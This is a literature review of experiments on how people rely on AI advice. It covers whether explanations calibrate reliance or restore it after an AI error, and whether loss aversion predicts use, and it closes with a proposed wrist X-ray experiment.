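*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. The first used RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 27 participants first answered each puzzle alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI.

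The explanations made people more confident in their answers but did not make the answers more accurate. People were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

In the second experiment, separate groups of 20 people got different kinds of help with RAVEN puzzles from AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw a language model's explanation followed right advice 84% of the time, but replaced wrong advice with the right answer only 16% of the time. For people who saw the AI's probability for each option instead, the figures were 76% and 38%. These differences were not statistically significant. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

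The third experiment used LSAT questions, again with groups of 20 and an AI that was right 60% of the time. This time, the language model's explanations helped a great deal:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
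| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, and even they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The results may have differed between the tasks because of the effort needed to check an explanation. A reader can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, but checking a paragraph about a visual puzzle may require solving most of the puzzle.

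The groups were small, so the result needs replicating. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, which found no significant benefit on LSAT questions with about 100 people in each group.

### Persuasive rationales

Language models can also write fluent arguments for wrong answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or experience. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer.

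The analyses raised average accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of all trials, but this figure understates the danger of a bad analysis because the total includes trials in which people started with a wrong answer or the model was right. When people started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time.

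They also switched away from a correct answer 5.6% of the time when the model's answer was right and therefore agreed with theirs. Since the model's conclusion gave them no reason to switch, something in its reasoning may have led them to. But Cheng and colleagues describe no group that saw the model's answer without its analysis, so the study can't show how much of the overall effect came from the wording.

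One participant gave up a right answer about a patient with earwax after the model raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. The researchers call this pattern consistent with loss aversion, but the participant may simply have come to think that hearing loss was more likely. Written reasons for changing an answer aren't enough to distinguish between these two possibilities or to estimate λ.

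### Seeing how a model works or being able to adjust it

In most of these experiments, people received the AI's advice whether they wanted it or not. But someone who has stopped using an AI must first decide to use it again. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether showing people how a model works makes them more willing to use it.

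Their 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a model's forecasts were off by 80 bicycles on average. About half also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts. The researchers also varied how much control people had over those forecasts:

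- Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or forecast alone.
- Some could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles if they chose the model.
- The rest saw every forecast and could change it as much as they liked, so they had no choice of forecaster to make.

The 180 people in the first two groups chose once whether to use the model, before making 20 forecasts. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = .724). Letting people adjust forecasts raised the share who chose the model much more, from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = .003).

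This result is weak evidence that transparency has no effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in choice runs from 11 percentage points lower with the graphs to 18 points higher. If the true difference were the 3.7 points seen in this sample, a study would need about 2,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Bohlen and colleagues published a power analysis for a different outcome, the size of people's forecasting errors. The average error was 108.8 bicycles with the graphs and 115.9 without them, a difference that was not significant (p = .09). They calculated that they would need 1,289 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size in their main analysis, or about 2,000 in a direct comparison of the two averages.

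The graphs were also a limited kind of explanation. They described the model in general instead of explaining each forecast, and people saw them before they knew they would have to choose a forecaster. The researchers did not measure whether anyone studied the graphs.

The result for adjustable forecasts agrees with an earlier paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), in which people predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test. In the first study, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a larger online study, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2.

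Loss aversion does not easily explain this pattern. The model misses by 17.5 percentiles on average, so adjusting its forecast by 2 can do little to prevent a loss. Yet almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10. Learning does not explain the pattern well either, because everyone had the same information about the model's accuracy. The researchers suggest that people want some control over the result, however little.

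People also want to be able to adjust forecasts made by another person. In another study, letting people adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

Bohlen and colleagues told people the model's average error but did not let them see it fail before they chose. Their study tested whether transparency attracts new users, who may respond differently from people who have just seen the model make a bad mistake.

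In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people made ten forecasts with a model, learned the average error of those forecasts, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% kept using the model in some way. Among those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use them unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not.

The comparison is not quite fair, because people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts themselves and so had no feedback on how well they would do. An earlier draft concluded that being able to adjust forecasts made people more tolerant of errors, but the researchers dropped that claim from the final abstract. Participants also saw only an average error for the round, which may affect them less than seeing a single forecast go badly wrong.

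## Do explanations restore reliance after an error?

After an AI error, an explanation can limit how far reliance falls or help it recover. Suppose one hospital's X-ray aid explains its advice, and 90% of the doctors there follow it. After a widely discussed miss, 75% follow it the next day and 78% a week later. At a second hospital, where the aid gives no explanations, the figures are 90%, 50% and 70%. The explanations seem to have helped, since reliance fell by 15 percentage points with them and 40 without. But a study that reported only the recovery would make them look harmful, because reliance rose again by 3 points with them and 20 without.

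Few experiments include an error, an explanation and a comparison group that gets no explanation. Several of those measure only trust.

### An advisor at a lemonade stand

The most informative test of reliance is a web game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), in which 449 American online workers ran a lemonade stand for 14 days. Each day, players saw the price of lemons (about half a coin per cup) and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then chose how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. Customers wanted 8 to 10 cups on a sunny day, 3 to 7 on a cloudy day and at most 2 on a rainy day. Each cup sold for one coin (2 cents), and unsold cups went to waste. Players earned their first 20 coins by doing simple sums, so that they would think of the money as their own.

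From day 3, players chose a number of cups, then saw an advisor's number and either switched to it or kept their own. The share who switched, which the researchers call adoption, measures reliance. The advice matched demand exactly through day 6. On day 7 the forecast was sunny, the advisor recommended 10 cups, and customers wanted none. The advice was accurate again from day 8, so returning to it was the right choice.

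A player who followed the advice on day 7 lost about 5 coins, or 10 cents. But the forecast was sunny, so most players would probably have made 8 to 10 cups without the advice and lost 4 or 5 coins. If they compared the result with their own first judgement, they would have seen almost no extra loss from the bad advice.

Four groups received identical advice from an algorithm, with different text:

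| Group | What the text told players about the algorithm | Fall in adoption, day 7 to day 8 | Rise in adoption, day 8 to day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | 41% | 20% |
| Global | It uses several years of data from lemonade stands | Not published | 2% |
| Feature-based | It also uses the player's past sales and market demand | 16% | 2% |
| Performance-based | It uses several years of data and is 90% certain | 21% | 12% |

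These are relative changes. In the group with no explanation, 54% of players took the advice on day 8, which implies that about 92% had taken it on day 7.

Most of the players who stopped relying on the advisor had little reason to. By the end of day 7, the advisor had been exactly right four times out of five, while a player who went by a sunny forecast alone would match demand exactly only about 27% of the time.

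Adoption fell less in the groups given feature-based or performance-based explanations than in the group given none, but the differences were barely significant (p = 0.0498 and p = 0.0445). Ben David and colleagues compared several groups on several days, so one or both results could be due to chance. Part of the difference also arose before the error, because adoption in the performance-based group had grown less by day 7 and so had less room to fall. In regressions that controlled for age, gender and ratings of the advisor, adoption on day 8 was higher with either explanation than with none, but the differences were only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

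After two more days of good advice, adoption rose most in the group with no explanation, from 54% to 65%. It hardly rose in the group with feature-based explanations, where it had fallen least after the error. None of the explanation types significantly changed the recovery in the regressions. The game therefore provides modest evidence that explanations can reduce the drop in reliance after an error, but no evidence that they speed up its recovery.

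It also didn't test an explanation of the error. Players saw the same kind of text every day from day 3, and nothing on day 8 explained why the advice had failed.

The learning account can explain why "90 percent certainty" might soften a failure. Suppose a player who sees no explanation first puts the advisor's accuracy at 0.70, with the weight of two cases, while a player who reads the performance-based text starts at 0.90, with the weight of ten. Counting each good or bad day as one more case gives:

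```
                     day 3            before the failure   after it
no explanation       1.4 / 2 = 0.70   5.4 / 6  = 0.90      5.4 / 7  = 0.77
performance-based    9 / 10  = 0.90   13 / 14  = 0.93      13 / 15  = 0.87
```

The estimate falls by 0.13 without the text and by 0.06 with it. This fits the performance-based group's smaller fall and its higher adoption on day 3 (73%, compared with an average of 57% for the other texts), but not its lower adoption on day 7. It also does not explain why the feature-based group had the smallest fall, since its text contained no accuracy figure.

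Changing how players received the advice raised adoption much more than any explanation did. On day 11, players gained the option to let the advisor decide for them, without entering a number or seeing the recommendation, and adoption rose from 66% to 94%. Ben David and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to make financial decisions. Players who skip their own guess also have no judgement of their own to compare with the advice, which should make loss-averse players more willing to follow it. But with only cents at stake, some players may have just wanted to finish sooner.

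### Telling people why an aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, gave people a reason for an automated aid's mistakes. In three studies, students at Cameron University judged whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. The aid gave its own verdict on each slide.

The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when neither was warranted.

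The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that, in the first experiment, one aid made half as many errors as the participants and another made twice as many. A student who misjudges 20 slides in 100 should follow an aid that misjudges 10 and ignore one that misjudges 40. If a reason for the aid's errors persuades the student to follow it on 30 more slides in every 100, the student will make about 3 fewer errors with the better aid but about 6 more with the worse one. A designer who did not know which aid they had built would therefore do more harm than good, on average, by offering the reason.

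This result is stronger evidence than the lemonade game that explaining errors can raise reliance, because the explanation dealt with the errors themselves. It also clearly led people to rely on the aid too much. But the explanation covered mistakes the aid might make in general, so designers can't tell from this result how people would react to an explanation of one particular failure.

### Explaining a bad investment

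Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested an explanation that came after the failure and addressed it directly. They asked 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds to imagine taking advice over three rounds from either a human expert or an AI. The first recommendation turned out well for everyone. In Round 2, about two-thirds of participants learned that their fund had lost money. Half of them then read an explanation attributing the loss to a decline in the biotech sector, global interest rates and an overly concentrated portfolio, along with a recommendation to diversify.

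After each round, participants rated their trust in the advisor and their intention to keep using it, on scales from 1 to 7. Their choices were hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure whether people followed the advice. Average trust changed as follows:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Bad advice in Round 2, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
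| Bad advice in Round 2, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The bad advice sharply reduced trust in Round 2, by a similar amount for the human and the AI. Han and Ko conclude that the explanation repaired trust, because people who read one recovered significantly more between Rounds 2 and 3. But the groups with and without an explanation ended only 0.02 points apart, so the group that recovered more must have fallen further in Round 2. The explanation can't have caused that deeper fall because, according to the published procedure, people rated their trust in that round before they read it. Nearly all of the extra recovery therefore reversed the extra drop.

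A peer reviewer of Han and Ko's manuscript raised a similar concern, that explanation might not matter in Round 3. In a later conference abstract, which describes the same three-round design and number of participants, Han and Ko (2026) report that explanations repaired 79–92% of the initial damage. The averages in the earlier paper don't fit that figure. Trust ended above its starting point in every group, so it recovered by more than 100% with or without an explanation.

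Han and Ko also suggest that people with more financial literacy might respond best to explanations. These people's trust changed more from round to round, which the researchers interpret as a sharper fall after the error and a stronger recovery after the explanation. However, their analysis did not test whether literacy altered the explanation's effect. Changes in trust were at least as closely related to how independently people invest, which the researchers had measured only as a control. Neither trait has therefore been shown to predict whose trust an explanation restores.

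It is hard to say whether these investors should have returned. One losing fund is weak evidence against an advisor, and nobody could have foreseen every movement in interest rates. A portfolio with too much money in one sector is stronger evidence, because avoiding that is part of an advisor's job. An investor who read the explanation closely might reasonably have trusted the advisor less.

### Explaining only when trust is low

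An explanation that raises everyone's trust will help some users and harm others. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead varied the explanation according to each user's current trust. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They earned 10 cents for each correct final answer.

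Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for a patient with given symptoms. The AI was right 71% of the time, and its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A separate version for laypeople was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

The researchers first measured reliance without any explanations, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

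In the next experiment, the AI added a three- or four-sentence argument for its answer whenever a user's trust was below 5. At those moments, underreliance was 13–31% lower than in a group that never saw explanations, and final answers were 10–19% more accurate. In another experiment, the AI listed reasons it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. Overreliance at those moments was 10–23% lower, and accuracy was 8–20% higher. The researchers combined the two treatments in two settings, applying each according to the user's trust at the time. In both settings, users who received the combination had the highest overall accuracy.

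Always showing the supporting argument worked less well. It made the doctors less accurate, and laypeople using the well-calibrated AI rejected even more of its correct answers when their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these users saw so many misleading arguments that they stopped believing them.

A language model had written an argument for every possible answer, so misleading arguments were common and users could not infer that the AI was correct just because it gave an argument. People with low trust still made better decisions after reading one, which suggests that they judged whether it was convincing. Sceptical users may be good at evaluating explanations. In the earlier experiments where explanations increased overreliance, few people had a recent reason to be sceptical.

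These results measure appropriate reliance, which most studies of repair do not, but they have limits as evidence about recovery after an error. Trust could be low because of one bad mistake, several small ones or a general dislike of AI, and the researchers did not separate these cases. They also compared moments of low trust between groups. Since explanations can change who has low trust and when, the people compared may have differed in other ways.

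Users who got supporting arguments also had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, so extra time to think could account for part of the benefit. In a further experiment, a forced 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance among high-trust users without any explanation. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice, did not help, but no low-trust group had to wait after the advice without also getting an argument.

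A designer using this method would also need to know how much each user trusts the AI. The researchers asked users about their trust after every problem, which few hospitals would accept. They also tried to infer trust from users' behaviour, but the estimates were not accurate enough.

### Apologies, promises and visible corrections

Most research that compares explanations with other ways of repairing trust, such as apologies, promises to do better and denials of blame, comes from robotics. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent review of all four methods that found mixed results.

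In their own experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked players' trust during a firefighting game with 38 players and a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a player's call for help because it was getting someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, the robot returned to help the player 30 seconds later.

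Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. It fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The explanation barely affected the drop but went with a stronger recovery, the reverse of the lemonade game.

The evidence is weaker than those ratings suggest. Players completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their average score fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 points with it. Players also needed the robot for some of the fires, so the study could not show whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

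The robot had not made a mistake, either. Its explanation showed that it had acted well, so a player had good reason to trust it again, whereas an honest explanation of a missed fracture could not show that the X-ray aid had acted well.

Trust is harder to restore when a robot fails repeatedly. Esterwood and Robert, whose work Webb and colleagues summarise, tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that violated people's trust several times. None returned trust to its original level. Webb and colleagues note that trust may not have had time to recover before the next violation.

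Learning alone could also explain why explanations fail to restore reliance after repeated errors. The new doctor kept following the X-ray aid when she counted its first miss as only half an error. If an equally convincing explanation persuades her to count a second miss as half an error too, her estimate of the aid's accuracy still falls to 1.9 / 3 = 0.63. That is below the 0.70 she gives her own readings, so she stops following it.

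The content and timing of a repair also seem to matter. One study that Webb and colleagues review found that an apology can help when people attribute a robot's error to a lack of competence. In another, a robot departed from a person's instructions during a navigation task. Explaining this by outside factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. In a simulated emergency, fewer people followed a robot out of a building when the attempt at repair came after the violation than when it came during it.

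Designers risk misleading users if they choose error messages by how much trust the messages restore. Blaming outside factors has an advantage by that measure, so a company that used it would learn to blame the lighting or the data even when neither was at fault. A promise to do better can also mislead users if nobody has fixed the fault.

Another option is to let users see the error corrected. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* with 157 people who played students planning courses with a human advisor. Some advisors overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the group, an AI caught the mistake automatically, the advisor asked an AI to check the plan, or the advisor worked without AI. Every student got a valid schedule in the end.

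Participants still trusted the advisors who had made mistakes less, and were less willing to use them again. The drop was smallest when the AI checked the plan automatically, but the difference was not significant. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the error. The study measured only trust and intentions, and a person made the mistakes, so an AI's users might react differently to a visible correction. But distrust remained even though the correction left the students with no loss, which is what one would expect if people had learned something about the advisor's competence.

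### Informing users or only persuading them

These experiments do not establish how an explanation restores reliance. It could show users where the AI went wrong, correct their estimate of its accuracy, or simply make it seem more credible, and these have quite different consequences for users.

Suppose the X-ray aid reads 95% of well-exposed films correctly but only 60% of underexposed ones, and one film in five is underexposed. Alone, the doctor reads 70% of each kind correctly. If an explanation teaches her to follow the aid on well-exposed films and ignore it on the rest, she will be right on 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% of films. If she learns only that the aid's overall accuracy is 88%, she will follow it on every film and be right on 88%, but she will do worse on underexposed films than she would alone. If the explanation only reassures her, she will follow the aid however accurate it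 is. An aid that was right on only 60% of all films would then lower her accuracy from 70% to 60%.

None of these experiments reported whether people relied on the AI less for cases that shared the fault and more for cases that didn't, so there is no direct evidence that an error explanation helps users tell which cases a fault affects. The "90 percent certainty" text may have worked by giving players a better estimate of the algorithm's accuracy. The feature-based text reduced the error's effect about as well without stating how accurate the algorithm was, although "several years" of data and a longer list of inputs could have made the algorithm seem better informed.

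Dzindolet and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence for persuasion, because giving students a reason for the aid's errors increased their reliance on it even when it was less accurate than they were. A reason can do this by leading students to discount errors. Suppose a student sees the worse aid misjudge 40 slides out of 100, and excuses 30 of those errors because they fit the reason the researchers gave. That leaves 10 errors on 70 slides, an apparent accuracy of 86%, which is better than the student's own 80%. Excusing the errors makes sense only if the student can recognise in advance the slides that cause them, and ignores the aid on those slides.

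## Has loss aversion been shown to predict use of AI advice or response to explanations?

In some experiments, people used AI advice less when they faced a possible loss, while in others they became more willing to use it. These experiments compared situations with and without losses rather than people with high and low loss aversion (λ), and none gave people an explanation after an AI error.

### Choosing an adviser under threat of loss

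In the experiment by Bizer and colleagues, 200 students at a German university chose whether a robo-adviser or a human expert would make an investment for them. Half could lose €3 of the €5 they had earned, and half could win €3. The robo-adviser was the better option in both cases. Of the students who could lose money, 23% chose the human, compared with 9% of those who could win it (p = .007). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 24 percentage points. The researchers had expected the threat of a loss to push students towards the better option.

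Loss aversion in the strict sense predicts the opposite. If the 9% chose the human by mistake, and such mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows, the group that could lose money should have made fewer of them, because λ = 2 doubles the gap for that group. In a standard model of such mistakes, doubling the gap squares the odds of choosing the human, from 9:91 to about 1:102, so only about 1% of that group should have done so. Probability weighting doesn't explain the difference between the groups either, because Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters reduce the robo-adviser's advantage from 10 percentage points to about 6 in both.

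Bizer and colleagues suggest that people avoid algorithms more when a decision feels serious, and that losing hard-earned money feels more serious than failing to win some. But the two groups differed in other ways. The first group received its €5 in banknotes before choosing and earned 10 cents per coded word, compared with 4 cents in the second. The first group also read that the robo-adviser had a 30% chance of making an unsuccessful investment, while the second read that it had a 70% chance of making a successful one. Reading about an algorithm's failures might put people off it whether or not they are loss averse.

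Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance*. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI, even when they had evidence that the AI was better. When they instead lost money from an endowment for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held for tasks of different complexity and different amounts of money. Even so, to earn as much as possible, participants should have delegated more to the better assistant.

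Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the change to greater situational awareness, meaning that people noticed and understood more of what was happening in the task. If so, the loss frame may have worked by helping people learn. People who pay closer attention are more likely to notice that the AI performs better, and anything else that held their attention would also help them.

But losses don't always make people more attentive. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), participants generally made worse choices with an AI helper than they had made alone. The decline came mainly from people in a loss frame, who put in much less effort once they had the AI's help. People in a gain frame did about as well with the AI as without it. The loss frame may therefore have encouraged overreliance.

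According to Bizer and colleagues' summary, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that framing a risky decision in terms of gains or losses changed people's trust in a human's recommendation but not their trust in a computer's. A choice between a human and an AI can therefore change even if opinions of the AI stay the same. If potential losses make a human adviser more appealing, people will choose the AI less often, as they did in Bizer and colleagues' experiment. If potential losses make the human less appealing, a preference for humans could disappear, as it did in Bockstedt and Buckman's experiment.

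### More serious decisions

The idea that people avoid algorithms when a decision feels serious comes from earlier research at the same university. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students to imagine running a business that offered one of six services. Each student chose either an algorithm or human experts to provide the service. Everyone received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded.

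A card draw determined success. The algorithm's pack had seven winning cards out of ten and the human experts' pack had six, so the algorithm was always the better choice. Students also rated how serious the consequences of the decision could be, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
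| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

Overall, 49% of students chose the human experts for the three more serious services, compared with 29% for the others (p = .014). Students were told the odds, so learning about the algorithm's accuracy should not have affected their choices, unless they didn't believe the odds given for a service such as self-driving cars.

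Loss aversion doesn't easily explain the result either. The students had no money to lose, and the extra €4 was the same for every service. They may have imagined harm to patients or passengers as a loss, but both options carried a risk of the same harm. λ would then multiply the expected harm of both options equally, and the algorithm would still be the better choice.

The services also differed in more than seriousness, for example in whether algorithms already do the job in everyday life. Each extra point of seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. The two sets of services differed by about 2.5 points on average, so seriousness accounts for roughly 10 of the 20 percentage points between them. The rest could be due to other differences, chance or imprecise ratings. Filiz and colleagues suggest varying seriousness within a single service, for example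 by comparing scans for life-threatening and minor conditions. They also cite an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences made no difference.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what people could lose and what they had to decide:

| Study | What was at stake | Decision | Effect of losses or seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizer and colleagues | €3 of earned money | Who makes one investment, with known odds | More people chose the human |
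| Filiz and colleagues | Imagined harm to other people | Who provides a service, with known odds | More people chose the human |
| Bockstedt and Buckman | Money from an endowment | Whether to delegate a task | The preference for a human disappeared |
| Lin and colleagues | Gains or losses in a risky decision | How far to trust a recommendation | Trust changed for the human only |

Attention could explain part of the conflict. In Bizer and colleagues' experiment, people faced a gamble with two stated percentages, so paying closer attention could teach them little. In Bockstedt and Buckman's, people performed a task and saw evidence of how well each assistant did it. A threat of loss might make people want a human in both settings, but also help them notice the AI's advantage when they can see evidence of it. Nobody has tested this by showing the same people an AI's stated accuracy in one condition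 and its track record in another.

People may also feel little loss when they lose money that seemed like a gift. Bizer and colleagues made students work for their €5 because people often take more risks with money they feel they have been given.

A framing effect would not show that loss aversion predicts who uses an AI, even if every experiment had agreed. We can't tell from the gap of 14 percentage points between Bizer and colleagues' groups which students would have chosen differently under the other frame. They could be the most loss averse, the least loss averse, or those most troubled by reading about failure. To connect the effect with λ, a researcher would have to measure each person's λ separately and show that the frame affects people with a high λ more.

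### When the advice itself looks like a loss

*Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence* (Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing losses and explanations together. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts on a rental site similar to Airbnb. They chose a price after learning that similar units had rented for $110 to $170. A human or AI adviser then recommended a lower price to some students and a higher one to others. Students could ask for an explanation before setting their final price. Every recommendation would have increased their expected revenue.

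Students were significantly less likely to follow advice to lower the price than advice to raise it. The difference was smaller when the adviser was an AI, perhaps because people consider AI more competent at tasks that depend on data.

Suppose a host first asks $150 a night and has a 60% chance of renting the unit, for average revenue of $90 a night. The adviser recommends $130, which raises the chance to 80% and the average to $104. The lower price costs the host $20 on the 60% of nights when the unit would have rented anyway, or $12 on average. The extra rentals bring in 20% of $130, or $26. A host who treats the $12 as a loss and the $26 as a gain will follow the advice only if λ is below 26/12, or about 2.2.

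That explanation depends on how the host thinks about the decision. If they compare their total income with the $150 they hoped for, they fall short by an average of $46 at the lower price and $60 at the higher one. Every outcome is then a loss or no change, so λ cancels and they should follow the advice. Raising the price can also bring a loss, because the unit is more likely to stay empty. So loss aversion predicts more resistance to lower prices only if people feel a cut in price more strongly than a cut in the chance of renting, as the Smith School of Business article suggests they do.

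Learning could also explain the students' resistance. A host who already expects to rent the unit at $150 has reason to doubt that a lower price would bring in more money. The experiment did not separate such doubts from a dislike of losses, and did not measure λ.

Jenkin and colleagues conclude that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice, even after allowing for whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Only about half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than the human. Many who did ask kept their original price.

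This is weak evidence about what an explanation would do for everyone, because students chose whether to read one. Those who asked may have been more doubtful from the start, which would make explanations look less effective than they are, or more open to persuasion, which would make them look more effective. But the result does suggest that if explanations are available only on request, many of the people whose reliance they are meant to rebuild may never read them.

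The loss in this experiment was also part of the advice itself rather than the result of a past mistake. A doctor whose aid has just missed a fracture has learned something about its accuracy, so the doctor may react differently from a host who rejects a $20 price cut suggested by an adviser with no record.

### Has anyone measured loss aversion and recovery together?

No published experiment appears to measure each person's loss aversion (λ) and then test whether an explanation restores reliance after an AI error. Han and Ko's experiment with fund investors has the most useful design, because they randomly assigned both the error and the explanation. But they measured attitude to risk with a single 11-point question, and reliance with three questions about whether people intended to keep using the advisor. These questions don't measure how heavily a person weighs losses or whether they follow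 the next recommendation.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) combined pressure, explanations and AI advice, and found that explanations could either raise or lower reliance. It measured risk aversion with the Holt-Laury test, in which people choose between safer and riskier lotteries. Every outcome in these lotteries is a gain, so the test can't identify loss aversion (λ). Someone may choose the safer lottery because each extra dollar matters less to them, even if they don't weigh losses more heavily than gains.

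The theory is more developed than the evidence. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) introduced the model in which users treat the AI's recommendation as their reference point, and it predicts how λ changes the threshold for following advice. An experimenter could test that prediction person by person.

### The missing experiment

An experimenter could train volunteers to read wrist X-rays for an hour and then give them an aid that is right 80% of the time. The experiment would have six steps:

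1. On an earlier day, volunteers accept or reject coin flips that mix gains with losses. They do this again a week later.
2. Volunteers earn $20 and then read 40 films. For each one they give an answer, see the aid's answer, give a final answer and learn the truth. They win 25 cents for a correct final answer and lose 25 cents for a wrong one.
3. On film 41, volunteers give their own answer, but the aid's answer counts. A random two-thirds of volunteers see the aid miss a fracture and lose $5. The rest see a film that it reads correctly.
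4. Everyone estimates how many of the next 100 films the aid will read correctly, and earns a small reward for a good estimate.
5. A random half of those who saw the miss read that the film was underexposed and that the aid is unreliable on such films. Everyone else reads a neutral text of the same length. All volunteers then estimate the aid's accuracy again.
6. Volunteers read 40 more films without learning the answers. The aid is right on 32 and wrong on 8.

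The aid's answer has to determine the payment on film 41 so that everyone who sees the miss loses the same amount. If volunteers could overrule the aid, only those who relied on it would lose money, and they might differ from the rest in other ways. The volunteers' own answers would still be useful, because people who would have been right without the aid may feel the loss more. The last 40 films come without feedback because seeing that the aid's advice is correct can restore reliance even if nobody explains the error.

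*Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, estimates λ with a simple formula that would also work for people. Suppose a volunteer can win $6 on a coin flip and will accept a possible loss of $4 but not $5. Dividing the gain by each loss gives 1.5 and 1.2, and their average, 1.35, is the estimate of λ. The possible losses should range evenly above and below the gain and appear in random order, since Zeif and Yechiam showed that uneven lists can inflate λ.

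Among the volunteers who saw the miss, the main analysis would estimate

```
share of advice followed = a + b × E + c × λ + d × (E × λ)
```

where E is 1 for people who read the explanation and 0 for the others. The coefficient d shows whether the explanation works better or worse for more loss-averse people. The experimenter should estimate it once for the films where the aid is right and once for those where it is wrong:

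- If d is positive for right advice and zero or negative for wrong advice, the explanation is better at helping loss-averse people rely on the aid appropriately.
- If d is positive for both, the explanation makes loss-averse people more willing to follow any advice.
- If d is close to zero for both, λ does not predict who returns, at least not in a straight line.

The experimenter should also compare people with low, medium and high loss aversion (λ), because prospect theory can predict that an explanation changes only the medium group's decisions.

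Comparing volunteers who saw the miss and the neutral text with those who saw no miss would show whether a miss reduces reliance more among people with a higher λ. The accuracy estimates would show how much of that drop is due to learning.

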